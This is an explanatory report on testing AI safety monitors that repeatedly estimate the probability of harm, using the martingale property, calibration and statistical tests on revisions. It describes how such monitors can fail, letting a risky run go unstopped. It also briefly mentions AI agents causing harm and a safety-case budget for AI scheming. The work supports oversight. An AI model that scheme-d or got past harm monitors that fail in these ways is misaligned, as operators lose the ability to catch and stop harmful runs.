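# Temporal-consistency checks on successive estimates of the probability of harm

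## Harm estimates for successive states, and why outcomes are missing

A temporal-consistency check tests a forecaster who estimates the probability of one event several times as information comes in. It compares the estimates with one another instead of with the event. This works because probability theory requires a coherent forecaster's next estimate, averaged over everything that might happen next, to equal the present one (the martingale property). The idea comes from the theory of probability forecasting, and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, uses a closely related one. The check is useful in AI safety because an evaluator who watches an AI agent at work can estimate the probability of harm long before anyone knows whether harm occurred, and sometimes nobody ever finds out.

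### The setting

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a household agent asked to prepare dinner. The agent turns on the stove, and while the water heats it receives a second errand, such as fetching a package from the porch. The safety rule is that the agent must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on. The agent has broken no rule when it leaves for the porch, but the danger grows by the minute, and a monitor is useful only if it detects that danger while the agent still has time to turn back.

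The *state* is everything the evaluator may use at one moment, including the relevant history. History matters because "agent on the porch, stove on" is a different situation after nine minutes than after one. Wang and colleagues handle this in their driving experiments by adding a countdown to the state. Once the light is green and the road is clear, the car has 100 control cycles, or ten seconds, to move off, and the monitor's input includes the number of cycles left. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states in one run. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and it includes any guard that can stop or alter them.

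The *harm event* is a precisely defined bad outcome with a fixed deadline, so that in every run it either happens or does not. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that would vet actions by their probability of causing harm. The paper leaves the choice of event to the designers and calls that choice a "very difficult normative question". A consistency check can use a debatable definition, provided the definition stays the same at every step. If "harm" covers more at the third step than at the first, the two estimates concern different events and can't be compared.

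The *harm estimate* is then a conditional probability:

p(s) = P(harm event | state s, policy π)

In words, it is the probability that the harm event will occur, given that the process has reached s and that the agent follows policy π from there on. This probability depends on the policy as well as the state. If a guard will call the agent back from the porch at minute eight, the agent is less likely to break the rule than it would be from the same spot with no guard. Bengio and colleagues rely on this dependence in their guardrail, which compares the predicted probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer.

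ProbGuard is one monitor of this sort. It uses recorded runs to measure how often the agent moves from one state to another, then computes the chance that a run will stay safe. In one case involving a stove, that chance is 0.86 and the user requires 0.90. The harm estimate of 0.14 therefore exceeds the limit of 0.10, and ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt. Other guards give no number. The guard that Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) train on partial trajectories in *JANUS* chooses among three labels (safe, unsafe, potentially unsafe). Labels can't be averaged, so most of the checks in the following sections do not apply to it. Developers have practical reasons to monitor whole trajectories. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a long-running model led to failures that the company's existing evaluations had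 not caught. OpenAI paused access and added trajectory-level monitoring before it restored a limited version.

### What makes an estimate good

An evaluator is *calibrated* if the event occurs in a fraction p of the cases to which it gives probability p. Suppose it gives each of 200 runs a 0.05 probability of harm. It is calibrated at that value if ten of them end in harm, but its estimates are too low if thirty do.

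*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) explains why forecasts should be calibrated overall, meaning that the average forecast should match the share of events that occur. A forecaster's own probabilities imply, with probability 1, that the two will match in the long run. If they don't, something the forecaster was certain of has not happened, which discredits the forecasts. Dawid calls overall calibration a minimal "sanity check". Very different forecasters can pass it. For example, in a place where it rains on half the days, a forecaster who announces 50% every evening passes, and so does one who announces 0% or 100% and is always right.

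Dawid tightens the requirement in steps until it separates the 50% forecaster from the crystal ball. If wet and dry days alternate, checking every second day is enough, because the 50% forecaster is then badly off while the crystal ball still passes. In the strictest version, the checker may pick any subset of cases using information that the forecaster also had (Tuesdays after two wet days, for instance), and the forecasts must be calibrated within each such subset. Any two forecasters who use the same information and satisfy this requirement must agree in the long run. However, this agreement holds only in the limit and doesn't settle any single case, and no method can guarantee forecasts that meet the standard.

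The *Brier score* grades estimates one by one. It is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, with harm counted as 1 and no harm as 0, averaged over cases; lower is better. An estimate of 0.2 costs 0.64 if harm follows and 0.04 if it does not, so five runs at 0.2, one of which ends in harm, average 0.16. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, split the score into two parts:

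Brier score = average of (F − η)² + average of η(1 − η)

Here F is the estimate and η is the share of cases with that estimate in which the event occurs. The first part is zero for a calibrated evaluator. The second part is small when nearly all or nearly none of the cases with the same estimate end in harm. It measures what this report calls *informativeness*, which is how well the estimates separate the cases that end in harm from those that do not.

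Suppose ten of 100 runs end in harm. One evaluator gives every run an estimate of 0.10. Another gives 0.02 to fifty runs, one of which ends in harm, and 0.18 to the other fifty, nine of which do. Both are perfectly calibrated, and their Brier scores are close, at 0.09 and 0.0836. But when one harmful and one harmless run are drawn at random, the first evaluator ranks them correctly 50% of the time, which is chance, and the second 72%, counting ties as half.

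The Brier score needs careful interpretation. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that even perfect predictions can score close to the value for a constant base-rate forecast, and that a low score is no evidence of good calibration. The second problem is severe when harm is rare. If harm occurs in one run out of 20,000, an evaluator who always gives the correct base rate scores about 0.0000500, and one who always gives ten times that rate scores about 0.0000502, which is less than half a percent higher.

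Dawid writes of objective individual risks that "there are no such things!", so on his account an estimate can't be compared with the true risk of a case. He treats risk as relative to the information used to assess it. An evaluator who sees only an agent's commands and one who also reads its reasoning can therefore give different numbers to the same run without either being at fault. Their numbers are still related. Among the cases to which a valid forecaster with less information gives 0.4, the valid forecasts of someone with more information will vary, but they average 0.4 in the long run. Dawid describes two forecasters, but an evaluator who learns more as a run goes on is in much the same position with respect to its earlier self. The consistency checks start from this relationship between earlier and later estimates.

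### Why outcomes are missing

Calibration, the Brier score and informativeness all require outcomes, and for harm events these are often hard to come by.

The most obvious reason outcomes are missing is that harm is rare. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for a company called RobotCorp. The case is meant to show that the probability of harm without human malice is below 1 in 20,000, with half of that allotted to mistakes and half to scheming by the AI agent. If these were probabilities per run, an evaluator relying on outcomes alone would need about 60,000 independent runs without harm to be 95% confident in the overall limit, and about 120,000 to be 95% confident in the limit for either mistakes or scheming.

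Harm can also come late. One of Dawid's examples is the probability that a prisoner up for parole will commit a violent act within 24 months, a forecast that can take the full 24 months to score. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, an AI agent sets up graphics software that depends on a particular driver, and later plans to install a newer driver for a different job. The update looks harmless on its own, but it would break the earlier work, and the user may not notice until they go back to it.

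Outcomes can also be missing because someone prevented the harm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Clinicians see a high probability, give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure holds. Anyone who later compares predictions with outcomes will conclude that the model exaggerates, especially if the treatment works well. Guards on AI agents have the same effect. In household tests by Wang and colleagues, the strictest setting, which halts the agent, cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, which also removed most of the cases that could have shown whether the high estimates were right. Waiting helps when outcomes are late, and a large enough sample helps when they are rare, but neither helps here, because the recorded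 outcomes are those of the guarded agent and the estimate may have been about the unguarded one.

### Many estimates of one event

An evaluator who gives an estimate at every step soon has thousands of numbers, but they are not thousands of independent test cases, because all the estimates in a sequence share one outcome. American football data have the same problem. The data behind *Analytics, have some humility* (2023) hold 229,635 first-down plays but only 4,101 games with a winner, and all the plays of a game share one result. *Exploring the Difficulty of Estimating Win Probability* (2024) measures the effect of this dependence in a simplified, simulated game. For fitting a model, 4,101 games of 56 plays each were only as useful as 56% as many plays with independent outcomes. With half as many games, the figure fell to 31%. These percentages would not carry over exactly to scoring a model,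 but the dependence that causes the loss is the same.

An agent's run can produce many states but only one outcome. Wang and colleagues learned each of their driving models from 30 recorded runs, with a state every tenth of a second. At that rate, a one-minute run yields 600 states and a single record of whether the car collided.

For calibration, then, one forecast for each of many events is far more useful than many forecasts of one event. A weather forecaster collects a new outcome every day. But unlike forecasts for unrelated days, successive estimates of one event constrain each other.

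### The example

The following sections use one small process to explain those constraints. A coding agent has to clean up a customer database, and the harm event is the permanent loss of customer records before midnight. The agent works on either a copy (state A) or the live database (state B). Each state leads to one of two further states, and then the outcome follows. The two branches at each fork are equally likely, and the policy stays the same throughout.

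| State | Reached from | True harm probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | – | 0.10 |
| A | Start | 0.02 |
| B | Start | 0.18 |
| A1 | A | 0.00 |
| A2 | A | 0.04 |
| B1 | B | 0.08 |
| B2 | B | 0.28 |

The probabilities in this example can be called "true" despite Dawid's objection, because the example specifies how outcomes arise and the probabilities follow from its rules, given the state. In 10,000 runs, we would expect 2,500 to pass through each of the four final states. Of the runs through these states, we would expect 0, 100, 200 and 700, respectively, to end in harm, a total of 1,000.

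An evaluator who knew every figure in the table would have an expected Brier score of 0.09 at the start, 0.0836 at A or B, and 0.0784 at the last state. Most of the score comes from chance, which no evaluator could remove.

A real evaluator does not have the table, so it has to estimate the probability of harm at each state of a run. On a run to B2, it might give 0.10, 0.18 and 0.28. The changes between successive estimates, here +0.08 and +0.10, are its *revisions*. A second run that goes to A instead adds three more estimates, one of them for the same start state, so the two runs give six estimates, or five if the start state is counted once. A test that uses only these estimates, with no observed outcomes, is an *outcome-free check*, so it does not cover the *final link*, the step from the last estimate to what happens to the customer records.

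## The martingale property of a coherent forecaster

### Statement and proof

Write p_t for the harm estimate at step t and I_t for the information the evaluator has at that point. The martingale property is

E[p_{t+1} | I_t] = p_t

Here E is the average over the possible next steps, given I_t. The *drift*, the expected revision given present information, is therefore zero.

The proof needs only elementary probability. Suppose the process is in state s and will move to one of several states s′. Each s′ includes the relevant history, so the law of total probability gives

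P(harm | s) = Σ P(s′ | s) × P(harm | s′)

The left side is the present estimate, and the right side is the average of the possible next estimates, each weighted by the probability of reaching it. The general version, which covers information of any kind, is the law of total expectation, or tower law.

In the database example the two branches at each fork are equally likely, so the weights are all one half:

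| Present state | Present estimate | Possible next estimates | Their average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.10 | 0.02 or 0.18 | 0.10 |
| A | 0.02 | 0.00 or 0.04 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.08 or 0.28 | 0.18 |

The last step works the same way if we count the outcome as a final estimate of 1 or 0. From B2, this final estimate is 1 with probability 0.28 and 0 with probability 0.72, so it averages 0.28. The property also holds over several steps, since the estimates at the four last states average 0.10, the same as the starting estimate.

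A coherent estimate can still rise throughout a run, as it does on the way to B2 (0.10, 0.18, 0.28). It can also be very likely to move in a particular direction. An estimate of 0.10 that has a 90% chance of falling to 0.05 is coherent if it otherwise rises to 0.55. When harm is rare, the estimate often falls slightly in most runs and jumps in a few. The size of a revision can be predictable too, since everyone at B knows that the estimate is about to move by 0.10. Coherence constrains only the average revision, which must be zero, so a tester normally needs many runs to find a violation.

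The proof assumes that both estimates concern the same event, that the evaluator still has all its earlier information when it makes the later estimate, and that the average weights each possible next state by its actual probability. Any of these assumptions can fail, which can cause the estimates to drift.

### Reflection, prevision and efficient forecasts

Statisticians, philosophers and economists have all stated this property in their own terms. The statistician Michael Goldstein wrote in 1983 about the "prevision of a prevision", using Bruno de Finetti's word for an expected value. He required a person's present prevision of a quantity to equal the present expected value of their later prevision.

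Philosophers call this idea the *reflection principle*, which Bas van Fraassen introduced in 1984. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, explains it with a weather forecaster who gives the chance of rain on the 6 p.m. news and updates it for the 8 a.m. news. Suppose he announces 50% in the evening, but his training manual implies that the morning figure will be below 20% whatever data arrive overnight. His procedures are clearly flawed, because listeners take the evening forecast as the best available estimate of the morning one, and his own rules imply that the best estimate is below 20%.

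Van Fraassen's general principle is that a person's current opinion must lie within the range of opinions they think they may hold later. This is weaker than the martingale property, and it applies even to someone whose opinions are too vague for exact numbers. For someone with exact probabilities, van Fraassen derives a stronger version:

P(A | my later probability of A is x) = x

Averaging over the possible values of x gives the martingale property.

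The original argument for reflection was about betting. A forecaster who thinks rain 50% likely should be willing to pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. If his probability is sure to be below 20% in the morning, he will then sell the ticket back for less than 20 cents and lose more than 30 cents whatever the weather. By 1995 van Fraassen no longer relied on such arguments, because they rest on a theory of decision that may be too simple. He appealed instead to the forecaster's professional integrity. An argument in *Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization* (2013) also avoids betting. If 0.3 is closer than 0.5 to every probability I might hold tomorrow, it is irrational for me to hold 0.5 today. For a family of distance measures that includes the squared difference, this leads to the rule that present probability should equal expected future probability.

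Economists have studied whether real forecasters satisfy the martingale property. Nordhaus's *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987) calls a forecast efficient if it uses all the information available when it is made. A weaker form of efficiency requires only that the forecast use the information in past forecasts, which implies that revisions are uncorrelated with earlier revisions. Nordhaus tested forecasts of the macroeconomy, energy consumption and oil prices, and revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests, so an upward revision tended to be followed by another.

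One possible cause is reluctance to change a published number. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) describes a forecaster who knows the best available forecast but moves only halfway to it from their own previous forecast. In the database example, an evaluator that does this reports 0.14 at B instead of 0.18. It then reports 0.11 at B1 or 0.21 at B2, which average 0.16. Anyone who has seen the first rise of 0.04 can therefore expect a further rise of 0.02 on average.

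### Forecasters who expect to forget or go wrong

Most objections to the reflection principle involve people who have good reason to distrust their later opinions. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) collects six kinds. In David Christensen's example, a drug makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take it knows what she will believe, but she has no reason to believe it now. In William Talbott's example, a man eating spaghetti knows that he will eventually forget this dinner and remember only that he has spaghetti on 10% of evenings. His later probability that he ate spaghetti tonight will therefore be 0.10, but it would be absurd for him to adopt that figure while he is eating.

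Van Fraassen's own test case is Ulysses, who expects that the sirens' song will convince him to steer towards the rocks. Van Fraassen argues that if the song takes away Ulysses' control over his judgement, what he says under its influence is not really his opinion, and the principle does not apply to it. If he keeps control, he should commit himself to changing his mind only for good reasons, and can then rely on his later opinion. Van Fraassen also thinks that a person who has forgotten a dinner should have no definite opinion about that evening. This may be right for people, but it doesn't help with an evaluator that has to give a number at every step.

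Briggs instead limits the principle. It binds a forecaster who is certain of two things: that she will update by *conditionalization* (her new probability of A will be her old probability of A given the evidence) and that the evidence will be true. With a few idealising assumptions, reflection then follows from the axioms of probability. For everyone else Briggs gives a corrected rule:

P(A | my later probability of A is r) = r − D

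D is the amount by which the forecaster expects r to exceed what the evidence will support. Suppose you are 90% sure that Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, and he is so persuasive that you will end up certain of whatever he tells you. Your current probability of heads, given that he will convince you of heads, should be 0.95 (0.90 for his knowing plus 0.05 for a lucky guess), so D is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. D can also be near zero because the expected errors cancel, so a forecaster who thinks she is as likely to overrate evidence as to underrate it should still come close to satisfying reflection.

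Forgetting is probably the most practical of these problems for someone testing an evaluator. An evaluator that can read only the latest part of a long log is in much the same position as the man with the spaghetti. Suppose that by the last step of the database run, it can no longer see whether the agent is working on the copy or the live database, so it can't tell A1 from B1, or A2 from B2. Its best estimate is then 0.04 at A1 or B1 and 0.16 at A2 or B2. Both figures are calibrated, because in 10,000 runs we would expect 200 of the 5,000 that reach A1 or B1 to end in harm, and 800 of the 5,000 that reach A2 or B2. But an evaluator that gave 0.18 at B now gives 0.04 or 0.16, an average of 0.10, so the drift is −0.08 at B, and it is +0.08 at A.

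Each estimate in this example is calibrated on its own, but the sequence is not a martingale. The two drifts cancel in the average revision over all runs, so a tester can detect them only by grouping the runs by their earlier estimate.

### One event with one deadline

The property applies to what economists call *fixed-event* forecasts, which are successive forecasts of the same event as its date approaches. *Rational Expectations and Fixed Event Forecasts* uses a survey in which Merrill Lynch asked fund managers to predict inflation at a date two years away. It repeated the question about the same date every month until that date was one month away. The data cover seven such events, typically with 23 forecasts of each.

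Many safety monitors estimate something different, such as the probability of harm within the next k steps. This is a new event each time, because the deadline moves with the process. Suppose an agent has ten steps to carry out and only the fifth is dangerous, with a 10% chance of harm. Before each of the first three steps, the probability of harm within the next two steps is zero. Before the fourth it is 0.10, because the next two steps now include the dangerous one. Anyone who knew the schedule could have predicted this rise, but it is not incoherent. The probability of harm by the end of the tenth step is 0.10 at all four moments. A tester who wants to use the martingale property should therefore ask for estimates with a fixed deadline, even if the monitor also reports estimates with a moving one.

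Suppose a forecast has a fixed deadline ten steps away, and each step carries a 1% chance of harm, given that none has happened yet. At the start, the probability of harm by the deadline is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 0.096. After five safe steps, it is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 0.049. In every run that stays safe, the estimate falls at every step, which looks like strong downward drift.

The explanation is that some runs did not stay safe. Of 10,000 runs, we would expect about 490 to suffer harm in the first five steps, and their estimate is now 1. The other 9,510 have an estimate of 0.049, so we expect about 466 more cases among them. The total is about 956 cases in 10,000 runs, which rounds to the original 0.096. The drift appears only if the tester drops the harmed runs. This is easy to do by accident, because a run often stops when harm occurs and the log then contains no further estimate.

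The simplest remedy is to enter a 1 for each harmed run. That entry records an outcome early, so the check is no longer strictly outcome-free. The tester can also use only the surviving runs, but their next estimates should then average (p − h)/(1 − h), where p is the present estimate and h is the probability of harm at the coming step. Here the average is 0.0865 after one safe step, slightly below the initial 0.0956.

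This assumes that the evaluator can tell whether each step was safe. If the loss of customer records would leave no trace until midnight, an uneventful step is no evidence of safety, and a coherent estimate stays at 0.096 until then. An evaluator whose estimate falls before midnight is treating the lack of an alarm as evidence of safety, even though a loss would not have raised one yet.

### From the last estimate to the outcome

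Wilkinson and Ferro work out exactly how the martingale property is related to calibration. For a single event, a sequence of estimates is *auto-calibrated* if

P(harm | p_1, …, p_i) = p_i for every i

For a coherent forecaster, the share of runs that end in harm, among all runs with the same estimates so far, equals the latest estimate. This condition is stricter than requiring each estimate to be calibrated separately. The forgetful evaluator fails it because runs with the sequence 0.10, 0.18, 0.16 end in harm 28% of the time, rather than 16%.

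Wilkinson and Ferro prove that a sequence is auto-calibrated exactly when the estimates followed by the outcome form a martingale. The tower law again shows that auto-calibration implies the martingale property. The proof of the converse works backwards from the last estimate, which matches the frequency of harm given all the estimates so far. The estimate before it equals the average of the possible last estimates, so it must match the frequency of harm as well. Repeating this step extends the result to the first estimate. The evaluator need not use all the information available to it, but each estimate must use at least the information behind the earlier ones.

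The theorem divides calibration into separate links. A sequence of n estimates has n − 1 links between neighbouring estimates, which a tester can examine without any outcomes, and a final link between the last estimate and the outcome. Wilkinson and Ferro illustrate the difference by taking an auto-calibrated sequence and replacing the outcome with that of an unrelated event. The forecasts are presumably now useless, but every link except the last still holds, so a test of the whole sequence would be unlikely to detect the switch. A failure among the earlier links is conclusive, unlike a single bad outcome, because estimates that do not form a martingale are not auto-calibrated for any event.

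### The forecaster's model and the true process

The expectation in the martingale property depends on which probabilities are used, and the evaluator's may differ from the real ones. Suppose the evaluator of the database agent believes that A and B are equally likely, but the agent chooses the live database in 90% of runs. The evaluator follows the rules of probability, and all its estimates from A and B onwards are correct. Its initial estimate is still 0.10, but its next estimate averages 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.164. The drift of +0.064 comes entirely from the evaluator's wrong belief about how often the agent chooses the live database.

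Molavi (2021), in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, shows how far this can go. A Bayesian's beliefs are a martingale under her own model of the world, but the people testing her draw their data from the true process. In Molavi's example, she begins with a probability of 0.5 for some hypothesis. A quarter of the time her probability then rises to 0.8, and the rest of the time it rises to 1. It never falls, which looks like a flagrant violation. But suppose that she believed the following:

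| Signal | Her probability of the signal with the hypothesis true | Her probability of the signal with the hypothesis false | Her belief after the signal | How often the signal really occurs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Any other | 0 | 0.4375 | 0.00 | 0 |

The forecaster in Molavi's construction expects contrary evidence about 44% of the time, and under her own probabilities her later belief averages exactly 0.5. The contrary evidence never comes, so under the true frequencies her later belief averages 0.95. Although she updates flawlessly, she ends up far too confident, because in the true process neither signal is informative and the hypothesis is true half the time after either one.

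Molavi proves that almost any pattern of beliefs allows a similar explanation. If the tester knows nothing about the forecaster's model, the only evidence against Bayesian updating is that she gives some probability to something she had ruled out. For harm estimates, this means an estimate that moves away from exactly 0 or 1, and even that can be explained by a signal she had thought impossible. More data do not help, because the result already assumes that the tester knows the true distribution of her beliefs. *Superconditioning* (2024) uses a related construction for people who can't say what they have learned, representing their change of mind as conditioning in a more finely divided space of possibilities. An evaluator may therefore be coherent even if it can't name the evidence behind a revision.

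Drift can still be informative. According to Molavi, the martingale test is valid when forecasters have correct beliefs about the process that generates their evidence, which is likely in a laboratory where the experimenter controls the process and can describe it. A tester can do the same with an AI evaluator by building a simulated task and telling the evaluator how likely each branch is. If drift persists in that task, it suggests that the evaluator is updating incorrectly.

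When the true process is unknown, the tester can ask the evaluator for its probability of each possible next state and the estimate it would give in that state. If the probability-weighted average of those estimates differs from its present estimate, the evaluator's own figures are incoherent. If the average matches and the evaluator gives the estimates it said it would, but real runs still show drift, its model of the process is wrong. The database evaluator with the wrong belief about the agent would pass the coherence check (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.10), but its estimates would drift in real runs.

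### What a violation means for the user

If a tester has established more drift than chance would produce, the event stayed the same, and no runs are missing, there are two possible explanations. Either the evaluator handles its information badly, for example by forgetting it or adjusting its estimate only halfway, or it has a wrong model of the process.

Both errors can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the operator of the database agent halts any run with a harm estimate above 0.15. The evaluator that wrongly expects the agent to use the copy half the time gives 0.10 at the start, so the operator lets the run begin. The correct figure, 0.164, would have stopped it. By the time the estimate reaches 0.18, the agent is already working on the live database. The evaluator with faulty updating, which moves only halfway, gives 0.21 at B2, where the true probability is 0.28, so an operator with a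 limit of 0.25 would never intervene.

Drift shows that two successive estimates can't both be right given everything the evaluator knew at the earlier step, but the user needs to know its cause before deciding which of them to trust. For the evaluator with the wrong model, adding the drift to the estimate gives exactly the right value, changing 0.10 to 0.164. For the forgetful evaluator at B, the same correction changes 0.18, which was right, to 0.10.

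## Statistical tests on the revisions

To test for drift, a tester looks for something the evaluator already knows that predicts its next revision on average. Let f be any number that depends only on information the evaluator has at step t, such as its present estimate or its last revision. If the evaluator is coherent and has the right model of the process, the martingale property implies

E[f × (p_{t+1} − p_t)] = 0

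Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, call f an instrument and point out that different choices of f give different tests of the martingale property. A test is unlikely to detect an error unless f is related to that error.

### Mean revisions and regressions

The simplest choice is f = 1, which amounts to checking that the revisions average zero. This detects one-sided drift, for example in an evaluator that starts most runs too high and then comes down. It misses errors that cancel. The evaluator from the previous section that averages each new estimate with its old one makes errors of this kind:

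| State | Best estimate | Halfway evaluator | Its possible next estimates | Drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 or 0.14 | 0 |
| A | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.03 or 0.05 | −0.02 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 or 0.21 | +0.02 |

Half the runs go through A and half through B, so the mean revision is zero at both steps. To find the fault, the tester can fit a regression to the revisions:

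p_{t+1} − p_t = a + b × p_t + c × (p_t − p_{t−1}) + error

For a coherent evaluator, a, b and c are all zero. In the database example, every run starts at 0.10, so the present estimate and the last revision give the same information, and the tester should use only one of them. The last revision is −0.04 at A and +0.04 at B, and the drifts that follow are −0.02 and +0.02, which gives a slope of 0.5. This means that after each revision, the estimate moves further in the same direction, on average by half the size of that revision.

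The regression can also include anything else the evaluator could see. Suppose the estimate tends to rise one step after the agent asks for permission to delete files. The request was in the log when the evaluator gave its earlier estimate, so the evaluator was slow to use it.

The usual formulas for the uncertainty of a regression slope assume that revisions are about equally variable from every starting point, but revisions of probabilities are not. In the example, the best estimate moves by 0.02 from A and by 0.10 from B. Augenblick and Rabin simulated sets of 100 belief sequences from a perfect Bayesian and applied tests at the 5% level. The ordinary correlation test wrongly rejected the hypothesis that the beliefs were Bayesian 67% of the time, and two standard tests that use several earlier revisions did so every time. Standard errors that allow for unequal variability reduced the false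 rejection rate to about 5%.

### Movement and uncertainty reduction

Augenblick and Rabin's own test starts from the idea that someone who keeps changing her mind ought to be learning something. They measure *movement* by the squared revision, (p_{t+1} − p_t)², and *uncertainty* by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty:

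E[(p_{t+1} − p_t)²] = E[p_t(1 − p_t) − p_{t+1}(1 − p_{t+1})]

To prove this, subtract the right side from the left and multiply out. The squares of p_{t+1} cancel, and what remains is

E[(2p_t − 1)(p_t − p_{t+1})]

The first factor depends only on the present estimate, so it is a valid f, and the expression is zero by the martingale property.

In the database example, uncertainty at the start is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. It is 0.0196 at A and 0.1476 at B, an average of 0.0836, so the expected reduction is 0.0064. The best estimate moves by 0.08 whether the run goes to A or B, so its squared movement is also 0.0064. At the second step, the expected reduction and the expected squared movement are both 0.0052. The equality holds only on average. On a run to B, the evaluator becomes less certain because 0.18 is closer to 0.5 than 0.10 is.

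A tester would normally report the ratio of average movement to average uncertainty reduction, which should be close to 1. A ratio above 1 means that the estimates tend to drift towards 0.5, and a ratio below 1 means that they tend to drift away from it. The test can't detect errors in revisions that start from exactly 0.5, where f is zero, so an evaluator that always moved from 0.50 to 0.75 would pass.

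If we count the outcome as a final estimate of 0 or 1, no uncertainty remains at the end, so the expected movement over a whole run is p_0(1 − p_0), however the information arrives. Since movement is never negative, large totals must be rare, and we can reject a single run for moving too much. For a run that starts at 0.10, Augenblick and Rabin's bound implies that a coherent forecaster's total exceeds 1.64 at most 5% of the time. An estimate that goes from 0.10 to 0.90, back to 0.10 and up to 0.90 again has a total of 1.92, so we would reject it at the 5% level. We can't reject a single run for moving too little, because a coherent estimate can reach its final value in many tiny steps.

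Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of data. The first contains 593,218 probability estimates by 3,408 volunteers on 291 geopolitical events. Movement was 1.20 times uncertainty reduction when they added the outcome to each sequence, and 1.32 times when they left it out. Excess movement also appears to be a personal trait. Among forecasters who made an above-average number of estimates, its correlation between the first and second halves of the year was 0.71.

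The second set comes from FanGraphs, a website that computes each baseball team's chance of winning after every play. Its ratio was 0.931 over 11,753 games. Augenblick and Rabin suggest several possible causes, including changes in the game over the years and an algorithm that uses the current situation but not how it arose. They note that the algorithm is still well calibrated. The third set consists of prices from the betting exchange Betfair. Its ratio was 1.046, which fell to 1.012 without the smallest trades. The ratio is close to 1 because prices overreacted in earlier periods and underreacted in later ones, and these errors offset each other.

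A much larger excess appears in a survey of Americans' wage expectations. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, used the probabilities that 2,456 respondents gave, in surveys four months apart, to six ranges for their best job offer. Movement was 5.18 times uncertainty reduction. The respondents may have overreacted to news, but Brown and Chan show that a wrong starting belief is enough to produce an excess, even when someone updates perfectly. If she gives 0.7 to an event that happens half the time, and then learns whether it happened, the expected movement is 0.29 and the uncertainty reduction is 0.21.

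Harm estimates differ from these data because most of them are close to zero. If every estimate is below 0.05, then 2p − 1 always lies between −1 and −0.9. Because f is then nearly constant, the movement test is nearly the same as checking the mean revision, and excess movement indicates little more than upward drift. The halfway evaluator shows how this weakens the test. Its second step has a movement of 0.0017 and an uncertainty reduction of 0.0033, a ratio of about one half, but the difference is only 0.0016 per run, which is hard to detect in a small sample.

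### Synthetic outcomes

Wilkinson and Ferro, whose theorem connects the martingale property with calibration, also propose a test based on it. They replace the missing outcome of each estimate with a random draw from the next estimate. For a yes/no event, if the halfway evaluator gives 0.14 at B and then 0.21 at B2, the tester draws "harm" with probability 0.21 and "no harm" otherwise, and compares the estimate of 0.14 with the result. If the estimates form a martingale, then among all cases with an estimate of p, the next estimates average p, so a share p of the draws will be "harm". The tester can apply any ordinary calibration test to these synthetic outcomes.

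Of 10,000 runs, 5,000 are at A. The halfway evaluator's estimates there imply 300 cases of harm, but we would expect only 200 synthetic ones. At B the estimates imply 700 cases, and we would expect 800. Both totals are 1,000, so the tester has to look at A and B separately to see the discrepancies.

For yes/no events, the random draw discards information, because the tester already knows the next estimate was 0.21. But it lets the tester know exactly how the synthetic outcomes should behave if the evaluator is coherent, whatever the size and spread of its revisions. Wilkinson and Ferro know of no test of the revisions themselves that controls false alarms without further assumptions.

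Wilkinson and Ferro's full method also covers forecasts of a quantity, such as the number of records lost. The tester draws a value from the later forecast and finds the probability that the earlier forecast gave to that value or anything lower. They call the result a synthetic PIT value, after the *probability integral transform*, the standard name for the same calculation done with the actual outcome. For a coherent forecaster, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are independent of one another and of the earlier forecasts.

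Wilkinson and Ferro apply this to the smoothing forecaster from the previous section. After an upward surprise the next forecast tends to move up again, so the draws often land in the upper part of the earlier forecast. The tester can therefore predict the synthetic values from the past, but may miss this by checking only whether the values are evenly spread. For the yes/no halfway evaluator, the pooled values from A and B are within 10% of an even spread throughout the range. Wilkinson and Ferro suggest it may be better to also test whether the values are independent of the earlier forecasts.

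In another example, the forecaster predicts the total of a series of random steps and believes that each step has a variance of 4 when it is really 1. The centre of each forecast is correct, so revisions of the centre average zero and are uncorrelated, and the older tests on revisions do not detect the error. But the synthetic draws land near the middle of the earlier forecast too often. Their variance, scaled so that it should be 1, is 0.925 when ten steps remain and 0.625 when two remain.

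A yes/no estimate has no separate variance to overstate, but the same mistake can make the estimate drift in one direction. Suppose harm means that the total of two such steps exceeds 3. The true probability at the start is 0.017, but the forecaster who overstates the variance starts at 0.144, and after the first step the estimate averages 0.090. When harm lies in the tail of a distribution, the estimates of an evaluator that exaggerates the uncertainty will start too high and fall as the deadline approaches.

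Wilkinson and Ferro also construct three forecasts for which the synthetic values from neighbouring pairs look perfect, but those from the first and third do not. It is therefore worth testing some estimates several steps apart.

### What the patterns indicate

To connect the results of these tests with particular errors, Augenblick and Rabin use a simple model of faulty updating:

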